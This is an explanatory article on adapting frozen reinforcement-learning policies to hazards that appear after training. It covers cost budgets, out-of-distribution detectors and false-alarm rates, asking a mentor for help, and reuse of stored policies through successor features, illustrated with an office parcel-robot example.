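# Adapting reinforcement learning policies to unforeseen risks at test time, without fine-tuning

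## Fixed policies and risks that appear after training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Engineers use it for robots, self-driving cars and power systems, and more recently to refine language models. Training sets the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that turn an input into a decision. Operators commonly freeze these weights before deploying the agent, but the conditions around it keep changing. For example, a building manager may close a passage, a regulator may lower a limit, or a floor may get wet.

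Zero-update adaptation means changing an agent's behavior after deployment without changing its learned weights. In *TRAM*, Chehade, Bedi and colleagues use the term for agents that face a safety requirement written only after training. They want to avoid retraining because it is slow and expensive to repeat for each new requirement, and some operators may not retrain a model at all once it is in service.

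### The Markov decision process

A hypothetical robot carries parcels through an office building. From the lift, it can reach the recipient's desk in 20 steps along a corridor or in 30 by going round the back of the building. It earns 100 points for handing over the parcel and none for anything else. These figures are invented to illustrate the formulas.

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines with five parts: a set of states s (where the robot is), a set of actions a (where it can turn), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The discount factor, which is at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards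 less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. To compare actions, one asks how much discounted reward each leads to on average. That is the action value:

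Q(s, a) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], where s₀ = s, a₀ = a, and π chooses every later action.

For the robot at the lift, the corridor is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰, or 81.8 points, and the back route is worth 100 × 0.99³⁰, or 74.0 points, provided the policy does not turn back halfway. A policy that always picks the action with the highest value therefore takes the corridor.

Harm often depends on where an agent spends its time, and for that there is a second quantity, the occupancy:

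d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ].

It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. If the first 20 steps all lie in the corridor, the corridor's share is 1 − 0.99²⁰, about 0.18. Occupancy and reward together give the policy's expected discounted return J, as Chehade and colleagues derive:

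J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

With this identity, someone who has stored d can calculate the total for a new reward or measure of harm without running the policy again, as long as actions still have their old effects. The factor in front is easy to leave out. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) normalises the occupancy in the same way but omits the factor from the return. If each step in the corridor carries a one-point penalty, the correct discounted total is 18.2, but the survey's version gives 0.18, so a budget check would pass when it should fail.

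### Costs and budgets

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against relying on penalties for accidents to make an agent careful, because an agent with a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose the collision if it expects enough reward elsewhere. Suppose the parcel robot's corridor now has a 5 per cent chance of a crash that loses the robot 100 points but does not stop the delivery. The expected loss is at most 5 points and the corridor saves 7.8, so the robot keeps using it. If the penalty were doubled, the robot would go round the back, so its behaviour depends on a number that nobody can set with much confidence.

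A constrained Markov decision process therefore keeps harm in a separate account. Next to the reward, each step produces a cost(s, a), and the operator sets a cost budget B. The task becomes:

maximise J(π), subject to E[ cost(s₀, a₀) + cost(s₁, a₁) + … ] ≤ B.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds up the cost over one episode, which for the robot is one delivery. Other authors discount the cost as they do the reward. The best policy under such a constraint may have to randomise. For instance, the robot might take the corridor on some deliveries and the long way on the rest, so that the average cost is just within the budget.

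Because the budget limits an average, a policy can satisfy it and still take single actions that are plainly unsafe, as Tomashevskiy (2026) stresses in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. When even one mistake is unacceptable, the constraint cost(s, a) ≤ τ, for some threshold τ, has to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware.

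Solving a constrained problem from scratch can take too long for an agent already at work. Chehade and colleagues instead maximise a penalised objective, J(π) − c ρ(π), where ρ measures the policy's risk and the weight c sets how much reward to give up to reduce that risk. Choosing c poses the same problem as choosing the size of the crash penalty, except that the operator can choose c after training, when the danger is known.

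### Four ways the corridor can become dangerous

If the corridor changes after the robot has finished training and its weights are fixed, the robot's options depend on what information it receives and how early.

| Case | In the building | What changes in the formulas | What reaches the agent | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard someone can describe | Ceiling panels come loose and the manager closes the corridor | The cost function | A marked area on the map, or a formula for the harm | Before the robot sets out, if the manager is quick |
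| A new limit on risk | The manager cuts the steps the robot may spend close to people from 20 per delivery to 5 | The budget B or the risk weight c | One number | Usually at the start of a delivery |
| A dynamics change | Cleaners polish the floor and the wheels slip | The transition probabilities P | The robot's own record of actions and where they led | Only once it has begun to slide |
| A hazard nobody has described | A loose cable hangs across the corridor, and training contained no cables | The true cost function, which the agent's version no longer matches | Odd-looking sensor readings, or nothing | Possibly not before the damage |

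The closed corridor and the tighter limit are both specification changes. The world works as before, but the rules have changed about what counts as unsafe or how much risk the robot may take. The temporary keep-out regions, revised hazard maps and new thresholds that Chehade and colleagues list are changes of this kind. Everything the robot learned about moving through the building, including its stored occupancies, remains true, and the warning can arrive before the first dangerous step. The main task is to translate a warning such as "loose panels at the north end" into a set of states that the robot can recognise.

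A budget is simpler to give to the agent, but it shrinks as the agent incurs costs. At every step, Kwon and colleagues give the agent its remaining budget, which is the original B minus the costs so far. A robot that has used four of its five permitted steps near people is in a different situation from one that has used none, even if both are in the same spot with the same parcel.

On the polished floor, the cost function is still right because collisions are as bad as before, but the robot's predictions of which actions cause them are wrong. It learned its action values and occupancies when its wheels gripped the floor. The robot can detect the change from its own experience, but only after taking a few steps based on what it learned before. Staying within safety limits during training does not ensure that a policy will stay within them afterward. Kwon and colleagues cite diabetes control,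 where earlier researchers found safety violations on simulated patients not included in training.

The cable is the worst case, and how bad it is depends on the robot's sensors. If the robot has a bumper that registers contact as a cost, it can learn from the first collision. Research on agents that adapt from experience often assumes such a signal. For example, in the set-up of Kwon and colleagues, the agent observes a cost after every action, both in training and at deployment. Without this signal, the robot can repeatedly drag cables down and still record its deliveries as successful.

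Real incidents combine these cases. For example, a burst pipe makes the floor slippery, leads the manager to issue a closure notice, and may leave undetected live wiring in the water.

### What stays fixed and what may change

Neural networks learn through gradient updates. In each update, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a measure of performance, then shifts the weights in the direction that improves it. "Without fine-tuning" means that no learned weight is updated this way after deployment. This also rules out partial fine-tuning, such as updating only the last layer or training a small add-on while the main network stays frozen.

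A good deal remains open. If θ stands for the weights, the agent acts by a rule π(a | s, h, B; θ), where h is its recent history. Only θ has to stay put. The agent's designers may still use any of these:

- New inputs. The policy network in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes in a target for future cost along with the state, so an operator can enter a lower number and get more cautious behaviour from the same weights.
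- New scores. An operator keeps several stored policies and changes the formula that ranks their actions. Successor features, which are expected sums of state features under each policy, make the ranking fast.
- Memory. In-context reinforcement learning feeds the network a growing record of its own recent steps. With task and weights both fixed, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, any adaptation has to come from that record. The floor's grip is not part of the state the robot sees, which is why its history becomes worth reading.
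- Search. The agent tries out sequences of actions in a model of the world and discards those that break the new constraint.
- Filtering. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. In Tomashevskiy's version the policy network is left alone, and only the action that the vehicle carries out is different.
- Inferred coefficients. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) writes an unknown function f, such as the robot's current response to its controls, as b₁g₁(x) + b₂g₂(x) + … + bₖgₖ(x). The g's are neural networks from training. The b's come from recent data by least squares, a standard way of finding the best-fitting numbers.

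Fitting the coefficients b comes closest to fine-tuning, since fitting numbers to data is learning by most definitions. It does not count as fine-tuning here because the coefficients are a short description of present conditions and the networks that use them do not change. Deleting the coefficients therefore restores the original agent.

### Two methods that cross the line

Two systems from 2026 do update weights during deployment. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, TEMPO, which is for legged robots. It starts from the common pairing of an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates action values. The critic is normally unused after training, but TEMPO keeps it, frozen, as a substitute for the missing reward. The robot stores observations, favouring those where the critic predicts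 a low value, and every 128 steps it updates the actor with one gradient step to raise the critic's estimates. An added term favours actions on which the critic's predictions are spread out, to discourage the actor from relying on a few overconfident estimates.

One test used a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, with weight plates on two of its calves. After four minutes of adaptation, its mean score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. The score improved for all five commands, though by only two points for one of them.

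TT-VLA (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*) does something similar for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. It uses a second model to estimate the task's progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and rewards each action by the change in that estimate. Every eight steps, it adjusts a small set of add-on weights (LoRA). TT-VLA raised the success rate of OpenVLA, a widely used open model, from 36.25 to 42.92 per cent when the experimenters moved the object in the middle of a simulated task. Most of the other gains were smaller.

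Both methods work, then, at least modestly. Operators still have reasons to keep the weights frozen, and the two papers supply most of them.

Latency is the main problem because a walking robot cannot pause to train. On the Go2, adaptation used one of four processor cores, and TEMPO's long interval between updates reduces the load but slows its reaction to sudden changes. Liu and colleagues rejected a popular training algorithm because it has to sample many candidate actions for each update. They also note that practice actions move real objects, and nobody can reset the room. Memory is less of a problem for small networks. TEMPO's store of 16,000 observations fits in about three megabytes. A model with billions of weights needs far more memory because computing gradients requires holding many intermediate results at once.

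The missing reward is, to my mind's eye of any safety engineer, the deeper trouble.

Neither TEMPO's critic nor a progress estimate measures harm. The critic assigns value according to what training rewarded, so it can help a robot regain its footing on a polished floor but has no information about a corridor that closed this morning. A progress estimate would reward the parcel robot for every metre it gained under the loose panels. Alfarra and colleagues also concede that adaptation may suffer if the critic is badly wrong under the new conditions.

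Updating weights during operation also complicates testing, because after the first update the robot no longer runs on the weights that were approved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such updates may raise the risk of unsafe behaviour, and recommend limits on the available actions, explicit stopping rules and human monitoring. Their results also depend heavily on the settings. When OpenVLA updated at every step instead of every eighth, it succeeded on 40.42, 54.12 and 43.33 per cent of attempts at three test tasks, compared with 41.25, 54.85 and 45.00 per cent with no updates. With 240 attempts per task, those differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. TEMPO's adapted policies, however, did as well as the original when the simulated robot returned to normal ground. Freezing the weights keeps the components identical to the ones that passed the tests and makes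 the adaptation easy to undo, but a new input or a new score can still produce behaviour that nobody has seen.

### The work moves to before deployment

An agent that cannot update its weights after training can respond to a new risk only with what was prepared beforehand. Re-scoring stored policies helps the parcel robot avoid the corridor only if at least one of those policies goes round the back of the building, and Chehade and colleagues name the coverage of the policy library as a main limitation of their method. A policy that takes a budget as input must be trained on a range of budgets, so the training procedure in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* repeatedly draws a random cost target and a random environment. Kwon and colleagues train an encoder for the agent's history, a model of the dynamics and a set of cost estimators, then freeze them all. Tomashevskiy's filter needs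 no retraining, but its guarantee assumes that an acceptable fallback action exists in every state the vehicle reaches. The parcel robot may have no such action if it is halfway down the corridor when the panels start to fall.

The limit on fixed policies need not be sharp. Alfarra and colleagues also tested Rapid Motor Adaptation, an earlier method that infers a compact description of current conditions and passes it to a policy whose weights stay fixed. Its training covered floor friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and up to one kilogram of extra weight on the torso. The tests went down to friction of 0.1 and up to ten kilograms. Even that far outside the training range, inferring the conditions worked better than ignoring them, and adding TEMPO's weight updates improved the results further.

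It is hard to say what anyone should have prepared for the loose cable. No stored policy was trained to avoid cables, no budget accounts for them, and no cost estimator was trained on them. These tools can help only after the system detects that the corridor no longer looks the way it did in training.

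## Noticing a risk that nobody has described

The parcel robot has no cable detector, but its software can measure whether its sensor readings or the results of its actions differ from those in the training data. Researchers call conditions outside the training range out-of-distribution.

### Signs of unfamiliar conditions

One method is to train several networks on different random samples of the same experience. Each predicts the next state from the current state and action. Where training data were plentiful, the networks end up with similar predictions, and elsewhere nothing makes them agree. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, score the disagreement among M networks as

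z = (1/M) × Σ ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄‖², where ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of network m and s̄ is the mean prediction.

This score does not depend on what happens next, so the robot can compute it before moving. For the same reason, the score cannot reveal the error if a polished floor looks like a dry one and all the networks wrongly predict normal grip.

Novelty scores measure how far the current state is from the states in training. The simplest is the distance from the training average, scaled by how much each reading normally varies. Random network distillation instead uses two networks. The first, f, has fixed random weights, and its outputs serve only as training targets for the second, g. Engineers train g to reproduce f's outputs on the states the agent visits. The error u(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖² is small on familiar states and usually larger on new ones.

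The third signal is the error in predicting the next state, ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖². It can reveal the polished floor, but only after the agent has slid on it once.

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with nine kinds of fault that begin a third of the way through each episode. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen step after the fault than to a step from the same stretch of an undisturbed episode, so random guessing would get 0.5. The best AUROC was 0.999 for sensor noise and 0.927 when every movement became larger than expected. It was only 0.697 for delayed readings, which look normal individually, and 0.636 when the physics changed only while the main engine was firing.

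The same researchers then tried 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten frozen policies per task. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a detector called ACTI, which came first:

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average steps to first alarm |
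|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training average | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Next-state error | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

The last column uses a stricter threshold, at which each detector raises an alarm on about 5 per cent of normal steps.

ACTI compares a model that predicts the next state with one that infers the previous state. The backward model was unnecessary, since a forward-only version did about as well and raised the alarm slightly sooner. Most of the gain came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, and a smaller part came from subtracting the normal score for that point in an episode. The table's averages cover only four faults that the researchers could set up comparably in all six tasks. They exclude delayed readings and the engine-dependent change, so the table probably overstates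 how well the detectors work.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat larger detectors using two simple statistics and about 1/600 of the compute. But all these detectors score how unusual an input is, which is only loosely related to how harmful it is. For example, a harmless new poster in the corridor may raise the score more than a dangerous thin grey cable does.

### Most alarms are false

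Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of dangerous steps and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe ones, and 1 step in 10,000 is dangerous. A million steps then contain 100 dangerous ones, of which the detector catches 95. The other 999,900 steps produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 per cent,

or fewer than 1 in 100. An episode of 1,000 steps brings about ten false alarms, while a real one comes along roughly once in ten episodes.

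A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is also optimistic. At ACTI's rate of 12.8 per cent, the same episode would bring 128 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 1,350 would be real. The score is an average over recent steps, so false alarms tend to come in runs and would cause fewer than 128 separate interruptions. If the detector still caught 95 per cent of dangerous steps, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 safe steps for half the alarms to be real.

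*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which sets the detector's threshold from past errors, to guarantee a chosen detection rate. This guarantee does not by itself limit false alarms.

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate therefore depends on how the robot responds to them. Slowing down ten times per delivery adds a little time. Stopping adds more, and it is unsafe in some places, such as a corridor with falling panels. A fallback controller, a simpler policy that engineers trust, can bring the robot back to the lift, provided it also works in the strange conditions. Calling a person ten times per delivery would defeat the purpose of having a robot.

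### Letting uncertainty set the level of caution

The cheapest response is a gradual one, with no alarm at all. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, let a novelty score set how pessimistic the agent is at each step:

1. During training, the agent learns the whole distribution of returns that may follow each action, instead of only the average.
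2. In each state, random network distillation gives the error u, which the method rescales by its running average.
3. The error sets a risk level α = e^(−u). A perfectly familiar state has u = 0 and α = 1, and u = 1 gives α = 0.37.
4. The agent values each action by the average of its worst α share of returns, a measure called conditional value at risk.

The parcel robot can take the corridor, worth 81.8 points with a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, or the back route, worth 74.0. With α = 1, the corridor averages 76.8, so the robot takes it. At u = 0.2, α is 0.82 and the corridor is still worth more, at 75.7. At u = 1, α is 0.37, so crashes make up a larger part of the outcomes that count, and the corridor's value falls to 81.8 − 5/0.37, or about 68. The robot switches to the back route at u = 0.44.

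Greater pessimism helps the robot avoid crashes because the learned distribution of outcomes already includes them. It gives more weight only to bad outcomes the robot has learned about, so if training had no cables, it does not account for the harm they cause. The robot may still avoid a cable if general caution happens to lead it elsewhere.

Schubert and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots. They varied friction and body mass by up to 20 per cent in every episode for the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. They compared the method with a risk-neutral agent and with agents whose α stayed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. On Ant, the method's final return was at least 14 per cent higher than any other agent's. On Hopper, it was about the same as the best fixed setting's. On a two-legged walker crossing obstacles, the method fell about a quarter as often as the risk-neutral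 agent and a seventh as often as the fixed-risk agents, although two fixed settings earned more reward. On an easier walking task, it earned about 23 per cent more than a cautious fixed setting but less than the risk-neutral agent.

All these figures come from agents still in training. The risk level influenced behaviour through updates to the policy network, so it would no longer affect behaviour once the weights were frozen. A deployed agent could use the formula only if it chose actions by directly comparing their risk-adjusted values. Its engineers would also have to freeze the running average, or a robot that stayed in strange surroundings would gradually start treating them as normal.

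The paper's only test with fixed values uses a small grid with lava and wind, and it applies constant risk levels rather than the adaptive method. The researchers computed the values for a light south wind, then changed the wind. In a light north wind, the best risk level was α = 0.1, which failed in 22 per cent of episodes, against 33 per cent for the worst level. In an east wind, the best was α = 0.9, with 34 per cent against 49. Each setting had only 100 episodes, so chance may explain part of these differences. If the pattern is real, it is also a problem for the method, because both winds were unfamiliar and a rule that always responds to unfamiliar conditions with caution would choose badly in one of them.

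### Where ensembles and a catastrophe classifier helped

Better evidence on frozen agents comes from Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their first task was a five-by-five grid with a goal and one square of lava. Agents trained on up to 1,000 layouts and then had one try at each new layout. Running out of time after 50 steps was an acceptable failure, but touching the lava was a catastrophe.

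An agent using a standard deep Q-network, which estimates an action value for each move, still walked into the lava in some new layouts after training on 1,000 others. Two additions reduced these catastrophes significantly, even with very few training layouts. The first averaged the action values of nine networks that started from different random weights. In one example, following one of the nine networks would have taken the agent into the lava, but following the average kept it out. The second was a catastrophe classifier, a separate network trained on recorded moves to predict which ones end in lava. It blocked any move it rated too dangerous, then checked the next best. If no move passed, the episode ended. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than those using the plain network, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

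Neither averaging nor majority voting helped much in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels). The ensembles did about as well as a single agent, and slightly better with 10 levels. The researchers suspect this is because a bad jump in CoinRun decides the outcome several steps before the agent reaches the lava, while the fatal move on the grid comes only one step before.

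The ensemble was more useful as an alarm. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates into a warning score and tested it on 1,000 new levels. Including the standard deviation helped less when they looked ten steps ahead or used agents trained on 25 levels than when they used agents trained on 10 levels to predict a catastrophe on the next step. By then the agent is already in mid-air and cannot save itself, so the warning is useful only if someone else can intervene. Both tasks also had lava in training, so the tests used new layouts but a familiar kind of hazard.

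### Newer monitors and requests for help

Much recent work tries to predict failure itself instead of measuring how unfamiliar a situation is. A common design attaches a small network to a frozen vision-language-action model and trains it on recorded successes and failures. The network uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the current attempt will fail. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) found that such monitors become unreliable when conditions differ from those in the recordings used to set their thresholds. Adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions raised the monitor's average F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54 on a real robot arm running the model π0. However, more than half the runs failed, so a rule that flags every run would have scored 0.73. With a second model, π0-FAST, the improved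 monitor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for that rule.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a proposed action will lead to and estimates the risk before the robot carries it out. In CoinRun, this would mean judging a jump before take-off. Policies that sample their actions at random are harder to monitor, because their behaviour can vary greatly from one moment to the next. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor designed for such policies.

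Researchers have also begun to train policies to decide when to ask for help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) let a novice and an expert share control of one robot or game character, while a third policy decides at every step which of them acts. Each step the expert takes reduces the reward. The expert is absent during training, so the researchers simulate the collaboration to select the third policy, using an undertrained copy of the novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a policy trained with the expert under the test conditions.

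Results for language-model agents are more encouraging. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), reinforcement learning made agents better at asking the questions they needed and no others. Training on database tasks also improved their questions on software tasks, and vice versa. An agent can learn this skill before deployment and then use it with frozen weights.

Sometimes the robot can simply try again. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) tested retries on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The original policy succeeded 47.0 per cent of the time, and plain retries raised this to 59.1 per cent. Adding ten gradient steps after each failure raised it to 63.4 per cent, but this is no longer zero-update adaptation.

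### Why the best fixed policy needs memory

A plain retry can repeat the same mistake. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain why standard training encourages this. In a Markov decision process, the state contains everything relevant, so some policy without memory is optimal. But limited training data D fit many possible processes. Let P(M | D) be the probability that process M is the true one, given the data. Deployment is then like an episode in which someone draws M from this distribution and does not tell the agent the result. The complete situation is the pair (M, s), and the agent sees only s. A problem that was fully observed has become partially observed, and the hidden part is whatever training left undetermined. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, if the initial probabilities are right, a policy's expected return at deployment equals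 its return in this partially observed problem:

E[ J_M(π) | D ], averaged over the processes M that fit the data.

Suppose the robot must choose between two doors, its training data give the left one an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and it loses one point for each wrong try. A policy without memory that always takes the likelier door will try the wrong door forever in one building out of five. A policy that starts with the likelier door and remembers a failed attempt loses only 0.2 points on average. If memory is impossible, the best policy chooses at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. It takes the left door two times out of three and loses 0.8 points on average.

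The best action under uncertainty may even be suboptimal in every building that fits the data. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that can find the otters by reading a map or by looking through windows. Looking through windows works 95 per cent of the time. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo the windows are the better choice if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of maps. Ordinary training also discourages slowing down to check or asking someone, because doing so only wastes time where the agent has mastered the task.

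LEEP, a practical method, trains four linked policies on overlapping samples of the training levels. After training on 200 levels from each of four video games, LEEP beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth.

### Two buildings that look the same

Memory helps with doors because the robot survives a wrong choice. Suppose instead that a cable lies across the only route in each of two buildings. In building A the cable is dead, so the robot can drive over it and deliver the parcel. In building B it is live and destroys the robot. Everything the robot senses before touching the cable is the same in both buildings.

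A policy chooses its action from the history h, which is the same in both buildings, so the probability p of driving over the cable is also the same. The chance of destruction in B is p, and the chance of a failed delivery in A is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so no policy can make both small. Guaranteeing safety in B requires p = 0, and then the delivery in A always fails. More training cannot change this, and neither can a better detector, because it would receive the same readings in both buildings. Making both chances small requires information from another source.

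*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a similar problem "Heaven or Hell". It groups the usual ways around the problem by whether they assume that every error is recoverable, that the agent has enough prior knowledge to stay safe, or that the agent can get outside help.

In the worst case, an agent has to keep asking for help to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Even so, if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero, in some cases it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many separate regions that the agent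 never asks about most of them. It has to guess in those regions, and small risks accumulate. For example, a 0.1 per cent risk on each of 5,000 steps leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

If the mentor follows a sufficiently simple rule, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm asks the mentor for help ever more rarely and, in the long run, is nearly as safe as the mentor. It asks when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. Plaut and Liévano-Karim's team later extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward. A frozen agent can store the mentor's answers and use the same distance test, but the proofs cover an algorithm that keeps learning from those answers.

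Questions can also take a long time to become rare. If n numbers describe a situation, the 2024 bound on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows 100,000 questions in a million steps when n = 1 and about 720,000 when n = 10. The parcel robot's camera alone supplies thousands of numbers, so a person who already knows that the cable is live would do better to tell the robot before it sets out.

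## Choosing among stored policies when a new hazard is described

Once someone reports the live cable, the robot faces a specification change in which only the measure of harm is new. An agent with a library of source policies, trained earlier and kept fixed, can therefore evaluate each one under the new description and follow the best. It needs a way to do this without first running every policy in the corridor.

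### Valuing an old policy under a new reward

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into two lists of numbers. The features φ(s, a, s′) describe what happens in a step from state s to state s′. The weights w give the worth of each feature. The reward is their dot product, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results:

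r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

The parcel robot might have two features, one that equals 1 on the step that delivers the parcel and one that equals 1 on every step in the corridor. In training the weights were (100, 0). Let φₜ stand for the features at step t. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum in the action value:

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₀ · w + γ φ₁ · w + γ² φ₂ · w + … ] = E[ φ₀ + γ φ₁ + γ² φ₂ + … ] · w = ψ(s, a) · w.

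The vector ψ(s, a) holds the successor features, the expected discounted sum of each feature under the policy. It depends on the policy and on the physics of the building, and it does not depend on w. When the manager closes the corridor, the engineers change one weight and repeat the dot product:

| Source policy, starting at the lift | ψ for deliveries | ψ for corridor steps | Value at w = (100, 0) | Value at w = (100, −1) |
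|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.818 | 18.2 | 81.8 | 63.6 |
| Back route | 0.740 | 0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

Any penalty above 0.43 points per corridor step sends the robot round the back.

An algorithm that learns action values can also learn the successor features ψ by treating each feature in φ as a separate reward, because ψ(s, a) = E[ φ + γ ψ(s′, π(s′)) ] has the same form as the recursion for action values. The weights can come from a person who knows the hazard or from a regression on examples of the new reward.

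### Generalised policy improvement

A robot with several source policies could pick one at the lift and follow it to the end. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) chooses again at every step, taking the action with the highest value under any source:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a), where Qᵢ is the action value of source policy i under the new reward.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every source from every state. If each stored value is wrong by at most ε, then

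Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ), where Q is the action value of the combined policy.

To see why, take ε = 0 and suppose the robot takes action a, uses the GPI rule only for the next choice, and then follows the source that gave that choice its highest value. Its expected return is at least Qᵢ(s, a) for every source i, because it could have continued with source i and the rule selects an option worth at least as much. By the same argument, the bound still holds if the robot uses the rule for the next two choices, then three, and in the limit for every choice.

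The combined policy can beat all its sources when different ones are best in different places. However, it cannot plan to switch between sources, because it values each action as if the robot would then follow a single source to the end. Suppose one source goes round the back to the printer room and stops there, and another delivers to the desk, using the corridor if it starts at the lift. The robot could avoid the corridor by following the first source to the printer room and then the second to the desk. But at the lift, the first source has a value of zero for this delivery because it never reaches the desk, and the second has a value of 63.6 even with the penalty, so the robot takes the corridor.

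With γ = 0.99, the error term equals 200ε, so values that are wrong by a tenth of a point could reduce the return by 20 points, more than twice the difference between the robot's two routes. Taking a maximum makes errors worse because it tends to select the source policy whose value is most overestimated. Barreto and colleagues reduced this problem by continuing to update the successor features of whichever source policy was choosing the action, which a frozen agent cannot do.

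A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. If wⱼ are the weights on which the engineers trained source j and φ_max is the largest size the feature vector can have, the shortfall is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

The bound makes precise the idea that an agent should do well on a task close to one it has trained for, but the guarantee can be weak. Changing the corridor weight from 0 to −1 moves w by a distance of 1, and the bound then allows a shortfall of 200 points on a delivery worth at most 100.

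In practice the method did much better than its bounds guaranteed. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated four-room building with 12 objects in three classes. The reward for picking up objects of each class changed every 20,000 steps, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Over 250 tasks, the agent earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. However, the agent kept learning throughout, so the experiment measured how much a library speeds up learning. A second test, with a simulated two-joint arm, came closer to using stored policies without further learning. The agent trained on four target positions and improved on eight others that it never practised. Its features included the distance to each of the 12 targets, so its designers had described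 the unseen tasks in advance.

### Why a penalty on variance can miss a hazard

GPI compares average returns, and an average can hide a rare disaster. Gimelfarb, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, replace the average with the entropic utility of the return R:

U(R) = (1/β) log E[ e^(βR) ] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R].

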